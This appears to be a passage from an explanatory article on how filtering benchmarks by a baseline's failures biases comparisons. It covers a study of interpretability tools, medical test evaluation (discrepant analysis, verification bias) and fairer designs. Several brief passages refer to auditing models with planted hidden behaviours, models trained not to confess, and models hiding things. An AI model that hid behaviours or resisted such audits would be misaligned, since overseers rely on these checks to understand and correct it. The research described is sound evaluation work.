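The experiments become claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. Changes in between are left out so that a little random variation can't reverse the label. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits the agent chose to try.

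In the baseline condition, another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that a claim is true. In the other conditions, it can also question a white-box tool up to five times. The tools are an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words. The researchers chose them because such tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted behaviours.

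On 1,294 claims about Gemma, none of the three tools improved on the baseline's AUC of 0.814. They scored between 0.808 and 0.812. The result was the same with a second target model, with different tool settings and with GPT-5.5 making the predictions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did clearly worse with two of the tools, and its AUC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the natural-language autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues did not drop claims for being solved by the baseline, but they did select claims in other ways. They chose behaviours that a language model classed as unexpected, and these may have been harder to explain from the text alone, which would favour the tools. The quality filters may have had the opposite effect. They kept claims with a concrete cause, an effect that recurred in a repeat experiment and an edit that changed only one thing, which a careful reader may find easier to judge. The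 researchers therefore repeated the test on all 4,433 claims about Gemma without these filters. The scores were a few points lower, but the tools still gave no benefit.

### Why the tools did not help

The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but it almost never connected them. Of 479 true claims the researchers checked, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link for only three. It contained vaguer clues more often, but adding these to the baseline's predictions raised the AUC by 0.001.

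Planted behaviours may be easier to detect with such tools because they can show up as something unrelated to the conversation. If an activation oracle keeps mentioning a secret word that nobody has used, an auditor knows what to investigate. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, as with "max" and "min", and the difficulty is recognising that it matters.

One defence of the tools is that they are better at suggesting explanations than at choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. (The researchers already knew the answers when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing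 easier.)

The test is a limited guide to practical use. Anyone who can run the model could test an edit directly, but auditors mostly need white-box tools for questions they can't check this way. Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. The tools could only read activations, because a tool that changed them would come close to running the experiment. Nobody knows how well a perfect tool could do under that restriction.

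Anthropic uses similar tools to assess its new models, for example to judge whether a model knew it was hiding something. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of these assessments don't compare the tool with simply reading the transcript. They still consider the tools a valuable source of evidence about internal states, but would treat claims about causes only as "suggestive evidence".

### Gains and losses behind an average of zero

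Karvonen and colleagues do not report the tools' results separately for the claims that the baseline got wrong, so the tools could help on those claims even if their average benefit is zero. Their figures on changed answers allow a rough reconstruction of these results. If the model answers "no" to a true claim without a tool and "yes" with one, the baseline was wrong and the tool corrected it. The same reasoning applies to the other changes. The baseline got about 340 of the 1,294 claims wrong.

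| Tool | Baseline's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Score on the claims the baseline got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | about 60 | about 70 | 17% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | about 70 | about 100 | 21% |
| Sparse autoencoder | about 55 | about 80 | 16% |

If the researchers had kept only the cases the baseline got wrong, the baseline would have scored zero and every tool would have beaten it. On the full set, every tool introduced more errors than it corrected.

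The corrections are weak evidence that the tools found anything useful. A second run of the baseline would probably have corrected some of the same errors by chance. Most of the changes also went in one direction. With the natural-language autoencoder, more than 80% of the changed answers went from "this edit matters" to "it doesn't", whether the claim was true or false. Such a shift corrects some mistakes about false claims even if the tool's output is irrelevant to those claims.

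Some individual corrections and errors do seem to come from the tools' output. In one conversation, Gemma had to choose a channel on Twitch, a video-streaming site, and picked "xqc" because that name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of another tool. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. This led the predicting model to predict, wrongly, that changing the default would make no difference. The baseline had correctly identified the source of the name and got the claim right.

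To look for gains on difficult claims, it is better to select claims by the baseline's stated uncertainty than by its errors. Karvonen and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering. They kept the 933 claims to which the baseline gave a probability between 25% and 75%. This selection doesn't depend on whether the baseline was right, so it doesn't force the baseline's score to zero. The baseline's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.78 on these claims, and the tools still did not improve on it.

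### Recovering the prompt from the activations

Activations carry a lot of information about the text a model has just read. A tool can therefore seem to reveal a model's thoughts when it has only recovered the prompt's content and answered from that. This is called *text inversion*.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, looked for privileged information in the output of tools that turn activations into words. A model read a text about a subject, and a second copy of the model used the activations to answer a factual question about that subject, such as which currency a country uses. For comparison, they gave the second copy only the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two tools and the text-only copy both answered 64% of the questions correctly on average. With Ministral 8B, the second copy scored 68% from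 the text and 61% from the activations.

The researchers then trained another model to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations. Answering from the reconstruction alone also gave an average of about 64%, so the activations contained enough of the text to account for the tool's overall score. This doesn't prove that the tool relied on the text, and the tool did better than the text-only copy on questions about athletes. But if the text alone is enough to pass a test, passing it doesn't show that a tool found anything in the activations beyond the text.

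The model that puts the activations into words can also add its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues used one that had learned facts the target model had not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge. An auditor could then wrongly attribute that knowledge to the target model.

One good reason to want a filter is to guard against text inversion, since dropping everything that a text reader solves would also drop most successes that come from it. Karvonen and colleagues get the same protection without discarding anything, because their baseline reads the whole conversation and they score it on the same claims as the tools.

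Text inversion is a less likely explanation for the white-box successes on AuditBench, because the activation oracle and the sparse autoencoder read activations from general questions about the model, which don't reveal the particular behaviour. If a tool's output for such a question mentions AI regulation, the topic probably comes from the model's training. But narrow training may make this kind of trace unusually easy to find.

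## Medical test comparisons in which only some patients are checked

Karvonen and colleagues could score their baseline and the white-box tools on the same claims because they had measured the right answer to each one. Researchers who evaluate medical tests often can't get the right answer for every patient. Confirming whether a patient is ill may take a biopsy, so they check only some patients, and they often choose which ones based on the results of the tests they are evaluating.

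A *reference test* is the best available way to establish whether someone has a disease. A test's *sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. (In the constructed example, where every transcript contained a lie, the three standalone scores were sensitivities.)

### Checking only the disagreements

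In the 1990s, researchers evaluated new chlamydia tests that copy the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. They compared these tests with cell culture, which grows the bacterium from a sample. Culture misses some infections, so a better test would appear to give a false positive each time it detected one of those infections.

Many researchers dealt with this by using *discrepant analysis*. They ran both tests on everyone and ran a third test on patients whose two results disagreed. They changed the old test's result wherever the third test contradicted it, then recalculated the new test's accuracy.

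The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical tests, uses an imaginary group of 220 patients, 51 of them ill, to show what goes wrong when only some patients are checked. The example comes from its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007).

| New test | Old test | Patients | Actually ill | Actually healthy | Checked again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
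| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 | 1 | No |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 | 165 | No |

The new test flags 44 of the 51 ill patients, so its true sensitivity is 86.3%. It flags 40 of the 44 patients the old test flags, so its sensitivity measured against the old test is 90.9%. Suppose researchers then give a perfect third test to the nine patients whose old and new results differ. Its result matches the new test's for eight of them, and the researchers change the old result for those eight. The new test then appears to flag 45 of 46 ill patients (97.8%) and to clear all 174 healthy ones.

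The third test made no mistakes. The problem is that nobody rechecks patients when the first two tests agree, so the seven patients on whom both were wrong go unchecked, including six ill people whom both missed. A recheck can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, so the new test's figures can only rise or stay the same. The FDA points out that even replacing the third test with a coin flip would improve the apparent agreement. Here it would add four or five agreements, on average, to the original 211.

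Hadgu (1996) argued in the *Lancet* paper *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* that the chlamydia studies' estimates were too high and would remain so even if a perfect test resolved the disagreements.

### What the defenders replied

The best defence of discrepant analysis is that comparing the new test with culture alone is biased too. *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates* (1998) compared the two biases under conditions typical of chlamydia studies. Discrepant analysis biased specificity estimates only slightly, and generally less than culture alone did. For sensitivity, the result depended critically on whether culture ever gave false positives.

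In an imaginary group of 1,000 people, 100 have chlamydia. The new test finds 90 of them and gives no false positives. Culture finds 70. The two tests miss infections independently, so both find 63 infections, the new test alone finds 27, and culture alone finds 7. The researchers use a common version of discrepant analysis, rechecking only people who are positive on the new test and negative on culture.

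| | True value | Against culture alone | After discrepant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 100% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Sensitivity, if culture raises no false alarms | 90% | 90.0% | 92.8% |
| Sensitivity, if culture wrongly flags 9 of the 900 healthy people | 90% | 79.7% | 84.9% |

In the last row, the new test correctly clears the nine healthy people, but the researchers count each of them as an infection it missed. Discrepant analysis moves the estimate closer to the truth in that row and further from it in the row above. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) reaches the same general conclusion, that the revised figures are always higher than the original ones but neither set is always nearer the truth. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) reports that the bias is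 usually upward and that its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and on how common the disease is among the specimens.

So the defence holds for specificity, at least in chlamydia studies, but not for sensitivity. Researchers would have to know culture's error rates quite precisely to tell whether their sensitivity estimate was too high or too low.

The FDA took expert advice on the question in 1998. In its final guidance, issued in 2007, it tells manufacturers not to revise their results this way and calls the method "just a more complicated wrong solution". Manufacturers may report the third test's results, which can show whether the old or the new test is right more often when the two disagree. If they have no reference test, they should publish the original table and describe the figures as agreement with the old test, not as sensitivity and specificity. To estimate true sensitivity,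 they must also apply the reference test to at least some of the patients on whom the two tests agree.

Hawkins and colleagues work through an example of that remedy. Researchers run both tests on 3,000 specimens, then apply a perfect reference test to 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results. They scale each group's findings up to its full size, which gives the new test a sensitivity of 95.6%, compared with 90% when they judge it against the old test. This takes 800 reference tests, whereas evaluating the new test directly against the reference test would take about 1,450 for the same precision.

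Some studies still use discrepant analysis. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a study in Chinese hospitals, compares two DNA tests for chlamydia and uses gene sequencing to settle their disagreements. Sequencing agreed with the Xpert test on only 3 of 11 disputed urine samples, yet the study reports that the test's sensitivity on urine was 100% "after discrepant resolution". *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* follows the FDA's approach. Its researchers investigated the disagreements and published their findings, but left the performance figures unchanged.

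### Checking mostly the patients who test positive

Researchers can also get distorted results when they evaluate a single test. Doctors seldom order a biopsy after a normal result, so most patients with a confirmed diagnosis are ones the test flagged. Statisticians call the resulting error *verification bias*.

Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, gives an example in which 1,000 people, 100 of them ill, take a test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Researchers check everyone who tests positive but only a tenth of those who test negative.

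| Test result | Checked and ill | Checked and healthy | Not checked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80 | 90 | 0 | 170 |
| Negative | 2 | 81 | 747 | 830 |

Among the people the researchers checked, the test was positive for 80 of the 82 who were ill and negative for 81 of the 171 who were healthy, so its sensitivity appears to be 98% and its specificity 47%. The test actually misses a fifth of cases and clears most healthy people, but the researchers would conclude that it catches nearly every case and raises far too many false alarms.

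Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983. It uses the checked patients to estimate how many people are ill in each row, and then scales up to the whole row:

sensitivity = N₊p₊ / (N₊p₊ + N₋p₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of people who test positive and negative, and p₊ and p₋ are the shares of checked people in each group who are ill. In the example, p₊ is 80/170 and p₋ is 2/83. This gives 170 × 80/170 = 80 ill people among the positives and 830 × 2/83 = 20 among the negatives, so the sensitivity is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. The same steps for healthy people give 90 positives and 810 negatives, so the specificity is 810 / 900, or 90%. The test's precision, 80 out of 170, needs no correction because the researchers checked everyone who tested positive.

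The method assumes that, among people with the same test result, being checked is unrelated to being ill. That is true if researchers randomly pick which people who tested negative to check, but doctors usually pick the ones who worry them.

Alonzo also applies the correction to a real study of 487 emergency patients with chest pain, where the assumption is doubtful. The patients had a stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart under strain. Doctors examined the heart's arteries directly in 50 of the 80 patients with a positive scan and 28 of the 407 with a negative one. The correction lowers the scan's estimated sensitivity from 74% to 24% and raises its estimated specificity from 65% to 94%.

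The low corrected sensitivity depends on just 15 people. Of the 28 patients with a negative scan who were checked, 15 (54%) had diseased arteries, and the correction assumes the same rate among the 379 with a negative scan who were not checked. If doctors chose the 28 because of other warning signs, the rate among the 379 is lower, and the scan's sensitivity is higher than the corrected figure. Without any assumption about the unchecked patients, the counts allow a sensitivity anywhere from about 10% to 83%. The uncorrected figures are still wrong, because no set of diagnoses for the unchecked patients would produce both 74% and 65%.

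The correction is also unstable if few of the checked patients with negative results are ill, which is normal in screening. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe a hypothetical study of 500 patients in which doctors biopsy 40 of those with a normal scan. The corrected sensitivity is 77% if two of the 40 have cancer and 87% if only one does. They also re-examined a published study of a cervical cancer test, where the corrected sensitivity was 100% because none of the checked women with a negative result had the disease. A single case among those women would have lowered it to 70%.

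### Easy and hard patients

A test's accuracy also changes with the mix of patients. Suppose a scan finds 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. In a hospital where 80% of the tumours are advanced, its sensitivity is 86%. In a screening programme where 80% are early, it is 59%. Studying the wrong mix leads to an error called *spectrum bias*, which Ransohoff and Feinstein described in 1978. It affects specificity too, since a test may easily clear healthy volunteers but wrongly flag people who have a different illness with similar symptoms.

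The FDA warns mainly about studies that compare severely ill patients with very healthy ones and leave out the difficult cases in between, which makes a test look better than it is. A filtered benchmark leaves out the easy cases, so most scores fall. Doctors can usually define an early tumour by its size or spread, without using the scan they are evaluating, and can report accuracy for each stage. A benchmark builder who defines hard cases by the baseline's failures has no independent measure of difficulty.

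Some cancer-screening trials come closer to a filtered benchmark because they run two tests in series, and the first result determines who gets the second. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* examines the accuracy figures that such trials report for the second test, using values typical of mammography followed by MRI. The size of the bias depends on how common the disease is, how many participants have an elective procedure that can reveal it, and how likely both tests are to miss the same cancer. This last factor is the same overlap that affected B and C in the constructed example.

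### Comparing two tests without checking everyone

Researchers who only want to know which of two tests is better can avoid much of this with a *paired screen-positive design*, in which everyone takes both tests and everyone who is positive on at least one gets the reference test. The design is meant for studies that can't establish every participant's disease status, but it isn't always feasible. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes a planned comparison of two cervical cancer tests in which doctors could not ethically biopsy every woman and could not use the paired design either.

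Say that 10,000 people take an old test and a new one. The reference test confirms 60 cancers that both tests flagged, 30 that only the new test flagged and 10 that only the old one did. An unknown number of cancers, d, escaped both. The two sensitivities are

new test: (60 + 30) / (100 + d)

old test: (60 + 10) / (100 + d)

Calculating either sensitivity requires d. The new and old tests' sensitivities are 90% and 70% if d is zero, and 45% and 35% if d is 100. But both have the same denominator, which cancels when one is divided by the other, so the new test's sensitivity is 90/70, or about 1.29, times the old one's for any value of d.

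False-alarm rates can be compared in the same way. If the new test wrongly flags 450 people and the old one 250, the new test's false-alarm rate is 1.8 times the old one's. *Comparing dichotomous screening-tests when individuals negative on both tests are not verified* (1997) suggests combining the two comparisons into a single trade-off. Here the new test finds 20 more cancers but raises 200 more false alarms, or ten for each extra cancer. A health service can decide whether that is worthwhile without knowing how many cancers both tests missed.

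The calculation requires that each test give a clear positive or negative result and that everyone who tests positive get the same reference test. Many trials instead compare continuous scores by AUC and use a weaker check, such as waiting for symptoms, for participants whose scores are not suspicious. *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests* shows that this can lead researchers to choose the wrong test.

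A prostate cancer screening trial shows how little this design reveals about absolute sensitivity. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) analysed 403 men who each had an MRI scan, an ultrasound scan and a blood test. The trial offered a biopsy to every man with at least one positive result. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three tests, only one had a biopsy, and that was because software had flagged something on his MRI scan.

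Day and colleagues extended Begg and Greenes' method to three tests. The extended method infers each unchecked man's diagnosis from checked men with the same combination of results, so the diagnoses of the other 220 men all depend on that one biopsy. If the biopsy had found cancer, the method would have assigned cancer to all of them. The corrected sensitivities were close to the uncorrected ones, but this is poor evidence that the tests missed few cancers. Day and colleagues recommend checking a random sample of people who test negative.

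### Missing diagnoses and missing scores

In both medicine and benchmarking, a test's results can decide which cases count towards its accuracy, but the missing information is usually different. A medical researcher typically has every patient's test results but lacks some of the diagnoses. A benchmark builder usually has the recorded answer for every case, including the discarded ones, and lacks only the new method's results on the discarded cases. She can get these by running the method on all the discarded cases, or on a random sample that she then reweights, so she has much less need for a correction based on assumptions she can't test.

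The screen-positive design is also fairer than a filter based on the old test alone. It excludes only people both tests cleared, so each test loses the same number of missed cancers and none of the cancers it found. If the researchers instead dropped everyone the old test flagged, the 30 cancers that only the new test found would remain, and the old test would score zero. Dropping only the 60 cancers that both tests found would preserve the new test's lead of 20 cancers but make it look three times as sensitive as the old one.

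The medical problem does carry over when labels take a lot of work to produce. A developer comparing two lie detectors on a million real conversations would not know in advance which ones contain lies. Reviewers could read just the conversations that at least one detector flags. That would show which detector catches more lies, and by what ratio, but not what share of all the lies each one catches.

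Correcting a benchmark's answer key can introduce a bias similar to that of discrepant analysis. If maintainers recheck only the questions on which a particular model disagrees with the key, their corrections can raise that model's score but never lower it, because they don't check the questions where the model and the key share a mistake. Zhai and colleagues avoided this problem in Humanity's Last Exam by reviewing every question, whether or not the models agreed with the recorded answer.

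## Fairer designs for comparing methods

The number of cases a benchmark builder must run to avoid the distortion from filtering depends on what she wants to know. The constructed example, in which method A flags 700 of the 1,000 lies, B flags 800 and C flags 500, can show how many cases each design requires and what it recovers.

### Running every method on every case

In the simplest and most informative design, the auditor runs all the methods on the full set and, for each pair of methods, counts the cases that both solve, that only one solves, and that neither solves.

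| Compared with A | Both solve | Only A solves | Only the new method solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 680 | 20 | 120 | 180 |
| C | 320 | 380 | 180 | 120 |

This table shows the standalone scores for readers choosing a single method and the added coverage for readers who will keep A. Readers can also calculate the filtered scores from the last two columns.

*McNemar's test* shows whether chance could explain the difference between two methods. It ignores the cases on which they agree and asks whether the others split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates it with 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 and both miss 4. The new method solves 8 that the old one misses, and the old one solves 1 that the new one misses. If each of the nine disagreements were equally likely to go either way,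 the chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would be

p = 2 × (9 + 1) / 2⁹ = 0.039

which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test is meaningless on a filtered set. If researchers keep only the problems that the baseline missed, they remove every case on which the baseline beat the new method, so all remaining disagreements favor the new method. The baseline's one win would disappear, the split would become 8 to 0, and p would fall to 0.008. Six successes on the retained set would be enough for a "significant" result (p = 0.031), even if the new method failed on every discarded problem.

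Testing both methods on the same cases also reduces the number of cases needed. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a formula that for right-or-wrong answers comes to

N = 7.85 × (s − d²) / d²

where d is the difference between the standalone scores and s is the share of cases on which the methods disagree. With N cases, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 0.05 threshold. For A and B, d is 0.10 and s is 0.14, so about 100 cases are enough. If the auditor tested A and B on separate samples, she would need about 290 for each.

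Detecting small differences still takes many cases. Kotawala examined 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard, and 11 had too few questions to meet this standard. In one, two models were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag, and detecting that gap would take about twice the 10,042 questions available. The formula also treats the cases as independent. On another benchmark, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten had too few questions, and the number rose to 6 when Kotawala allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject.

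The main drawback is cost. Running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, can cost $9,337 in fees, according to a figure quoted in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026).

### Reporting solved and missed cases separately

An overall score can hide where a method succeeds. Once the auditor has the full results, she can report each method's score on the 700 cases that A solves and on the 300 that it misses, without further testing. B scores 97% on the first group and 40% on the second, while C scores 46% and 60%. Replacing A with C would therefore mean missing more than half of the lies that A now catches. Gururangan and colleagues reported their Easy and Hard sets this way, and Pando keeps its three groups of models separate.

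A's scores on the two groups are 100% and zero by construction, so the auditor should replace them with scores from a fresh run. In the version of the example where A's results vary by chance, a second run would flag about 76% of the lies that A caught the first time and 57% of those it missed. Without both figures, a new method that flagged 76% of the lies A had caught would seem worse than A on that group, although A would do no better if run again.

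Splitting the results doesn't correct wrong labels, which are still more common among the missed cases. The auditor can estimate how much this matters by rechecking a random sample of labels from each group.

### Sampling the discarded cases

If C is too expensive to run on all 1,000 transcripts, the auditor can run it on the 300 that A missed and on a random 70 of the 700 that A solved. Each of the 70 represents ten transcripts, so she counts it ten times. On average, she will find that B solves 68 of the 70 and C solves 32, which gives

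B: 120 + 10 × 68 = 800

C: 180 + 10 × 32 = 500

These match the full results, though each method has run on only 370 cases. The result from a single sample will typically differ from the average by about 1 percentage point for B and 4 for C (the standard error). The error is larger for C because C solves nearly half of the 700 cases, so the number it solves in the sample depends more on which ones the auditor draws.

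This is an example of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool in survey research. It divides each result by the probability that the case had of entering the sample:

estimated score = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the size of the full set, yᵢ is 1 if the method solves case i and 0 if it doesn't, and πᵢ is the case's chance of selection, which is 1 for the missed cases and 0.1 for the solved ones. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) proves that such an estimate is right on average for any grouping of the cases and any division of the budget, as long as researchers sample at random within each group and take at least one case from each. An ordinary filter fails the last condition because it gives the discarded cases no chance of selection, and no weighting of the retained cases can make up for that.

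The auditor could reduce C's standard error to 2 points by sampling about 210 of the solved cases instead of 70. But if she only wants standalone scores, she may do better with a plain random sample of 370 cases from the full 1,000, which would give standard errors of about 1.7 points for B and 2.1 for C. Sampling the two groups separately makes more sense if she also wants exact results on the cases that A missed.

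Predictions can make the estimate more precise. Suppose the auditor has a quick way to guess whether C will solve a case, such as asking a language model. In *prediction-powered inference*, which Kawano and colleagues build on, she makes a prediction fᵢ for every case and uses the sample to correct the errors:

estimated score = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ (all cases) + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ) / πᵢ (sampled cases)

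If the predictions were right for 90% of the solved cases, with errors equally common in both directions, C's standard error would fall from 4 points to about 2.5. Bad predictions would make the estimate less precise, but the second term would still correct any consistent overestimate or underestimate.

The sample has to be random, with known probabilities. Working with a dataset of chatbot responses rated by people, Kawano and colleagues were about twice as likely to sample a response if users had rejected it, but calculated average satisfaction as if all responses had been equally likely to be sampled. The error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average much less than 95% of the time. A benchmark builder who adds back a few discarded cases that seem typical could have the same problem.

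Reweighting also needs a discarded set to sample from, which AuditBench doesn't have because its builders trained the models not to confess.

### Scoring the baseline on a fresh run

Researchers who have good reason to study only the cases that a baseline misses should use one run of the baseline to choose the cases and a separate run to score it. In the example with random variation, the second run raises A's score from zero to 57%. This takes 300 more runs of the baseline, which is often the least expensive method to run in the comparison.

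A retest in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) shows how much a model's verdicts can change between runs. Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems on the first run and 8 on the second, but it gave the same verdict both times on only 11. These counts imply that on the second run it rejected 3 of the 9 problems it had missed on the first. On a benchmark made of those 9 problems, it would have scored 0% on the first run and 33% on the second.

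Rerunning the baseline removes only the part of its disadvantage that comes from luck, so the retained cases are still a poor basis for deciding which method is better overall.

### Selecting on one half and scoring on the other

Leaderboards have the opposite problem, because the model in first place probably had some good luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured it in *SOTA or Luck?* by randomly splitting the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into halves. They ranked the models on one half, then scored the top model on the other. Over 200 splits of each benchmark, the top model's two scores differed by 2.38 percentage points on average.

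They also developed a correction that uses the tasks already on the leaderboard. It repeatedly draws a random sample of those tasks, ranks the models again and records how far the winner's score in the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. The average excess, scaled to the size of the benchmark, estimates the luck in the top score. Subtracting it reduced the error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On SWE-bench Verified, where two systems shared the lead at 79.2%, the estimated luck was 0.9 points. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, including 7 times by less than 0.9 points.

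The same thing happens when researchers try many prompts and report the best one's score on the questions they used to choose it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first fix a shortlist of prompts and set aside a separate pool of questions. They split the pool many times, using one part to weight the prompts and the other to score the weighted choice, then average the results. In their experiments with 11 open-weight models, this sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. Researchers run a similar risk when they tune a new method on a filtered benchmark and then report its score on the same cases.

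Dividing the cases in half would not remove the bias against a baseline whose misses were used to select them, though. Baseline A scores zero on all 300 retained transcripts, so it would also score zero on either half. When a leaderboard selects a model, fresh tasks can show how much of its score was luck. The corresponding check for a filter, which selects cases, is to run the baseline on those cases again.

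Builders who choose whole tasks, as Ivanova and colleagues did, could split each task's items, using half to decide whether monitors fall short on the task and the other half to report scores. The luck that helped a task qualify would then not affect its reported scores. The collection would still favour tasks on which monitors are genuinely weak.

### Changing the filtering model

Researchers who need a hard test can filter with a model they don't plan to compare. In the constructed example, the second baseline, D, flags 600 lies, and its successes are unrelated to A's. Filtering by D leaves 400 lies. A flags 280 of them, or 70%, which matches its standalone score, so this filter doesn't put A at a disadvantage.

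Real models are rarely fully independent. Phang and colleagues found that a filter also lowered the rank of separately trained models with the same origin, so leaving the filtering model out of the comparison may not be enough. A better check is to filter with several unrelated models in turn and publish the ranking under each, which takes one full run per filtering model. If a filter already combines several models, removing one developer's votes at a time, as in M-GATE, needs no new runs. A weakness shared by all the filtering models will still affect every version of the test.

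Builders can also reverse the filter and keep the cases that the new method misses. A solves 20 of the 200 cases that B misses (10%), while B solves 120 of the 300 that A misses (40%). A does better against C, solving 76% of the cases that C misses, while C solves 60% of those that A misses. Filtering only by A's failures would show C beating A by 60% to zero, and filtering only by C's failures would show A beating C by 76% to zero.

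The two non-zero figures can be compared with each other. If x cases are solved only by the new method, y only by the baseline and z by neither, the figures are

x / (x + z) and y / (y + z)

If both methods miss some of the same cases, the method with the higher standalone score always has the larger figure. But the builder has to run the new method on the full set to find all of its failures, so she might as well publish the whole table.

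Comparing two methods only on the cases where they disagree also treats both alike. *I Am Going MAD* (2020) does this for image classifiers, choosing the images on which their answers differ most. This works well when labels are expensive, since people only have to label the chosen images. Like the paired screen-positive design in medicine, it gives only a relative comparison. A and B disagree on 140 transcripts, and B is right about 120 of them, which is good evidence that B is better but doesn't show that B's score is 80%. The method also assumes that both classifiers are reasonably good.

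### Measuring what a method adds to a toolkit

If the auditor already uses several methods, she can calculate a new one's *marginal contribution*, which is how much better the whole set does with it than without it. When A is the only other method, this equals added coverage, which is 120 cases for B and 180 for C.

Xu, Hutter and colleagues, in *Evaluating Component Solver Contributions to Portfolio-Based Algorithm Selectors*, applied this idea to the solvers in a 2011 competition on logic problems. They used SATzilla, a program that examines each problem and picks a solver to run. They built it with and without each solver and compared the share of problems solved. A solver called Sol ranked 11th of 24 in its category, but without it SATzilla would have solved 8.1% fewer problems. In another category, removing the winner lowered the share by just 0.4%.

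These results are more realistic than the added coverage in the constructed example, because SATzilla has to choose a solver by predicting which one will work.

Marginal contributions can undervalue similar methods. Two versions of a solver called March contributed 0% and 0.2% individually because either could replace the other, but removing both would have caused a 4% loss. Someone who saw only the individual figures might drop both.

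Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues, in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, propose a measure that avoids this problem. The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine that the methods join the toolkit one at a time, and record how many new cases each one solves when it arrives. A method's Shapley value is its average over every possible order of arrival:

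φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(Sᵢ and i) − v(Sᵢ)]

The sum covers all n! orders in which n methods can arrive. Sᵢ is the set of methods that arrive before method i, and v is the number of cases a set solves. A method that arrives first gets its standalone score, and one that arrives last gets its marginal contribution.

With only two methods, the Shapley value is the average of those two figures. Paired with A, B scores (800 + 120) / 2 = 460, and C scores (500 + 180) / 2 = 340. B scores higher even though C adds more to A, because the calculation also counts what each method achieves on its own. If the auditor is certain to keep A, she should use the marginal contribution. The Shapley value is more useful for judging a field of methods when nobody knows which of them a future toolkit will include.

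In one category of a 2014 competition, a solver called SparrowToRiss had the highest Shapley value, although at least one other solver could handle each problem it solved, so its marginal contribution was almost nothing. But most other solvers failed on many of those problems, so it would have added a lot to a smaller toolkit. Calculating Shapley values takes no new runs if the results for each case are available. Fréchette and colleagues caution that a high value doesn't guarantee a place in a working toolkit, because the program that picks a solver may not be able to tell when to use it.

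### The sparse-autoencoder toolkit test

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a toolkit test to find out whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling from a model's activations whether a headline appeared on the front page. The basic toolkit contained five standard kinds of probe, including logistic regression. For each task, the researchers followed three steps:

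1. Train every probe in the toolkit and choose the one that does best on validation data, which is separate from the final test.
2. Record the chosen probe's AUC on the test data.
3. Add probes based on sparse autoencoders to the toolkit, repeat the first two steps and compare the results.

With plenty of balanced data, the larger toolkit used a sparse-autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. An extra option can make a toolkit worse because a probe may score best on the validation data by luck. The researchers had expected the new probes to help most with small or unbalanced training sets, but found no meaningful gain on average there either.

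Some of the new probes beat the standard ones on individual tasks, and a benchmark filtered to only those tasks would have shown a clear advantage for the new probes. In the toolkit test, such a success counts only if someone could have known in advance to use the new probe.

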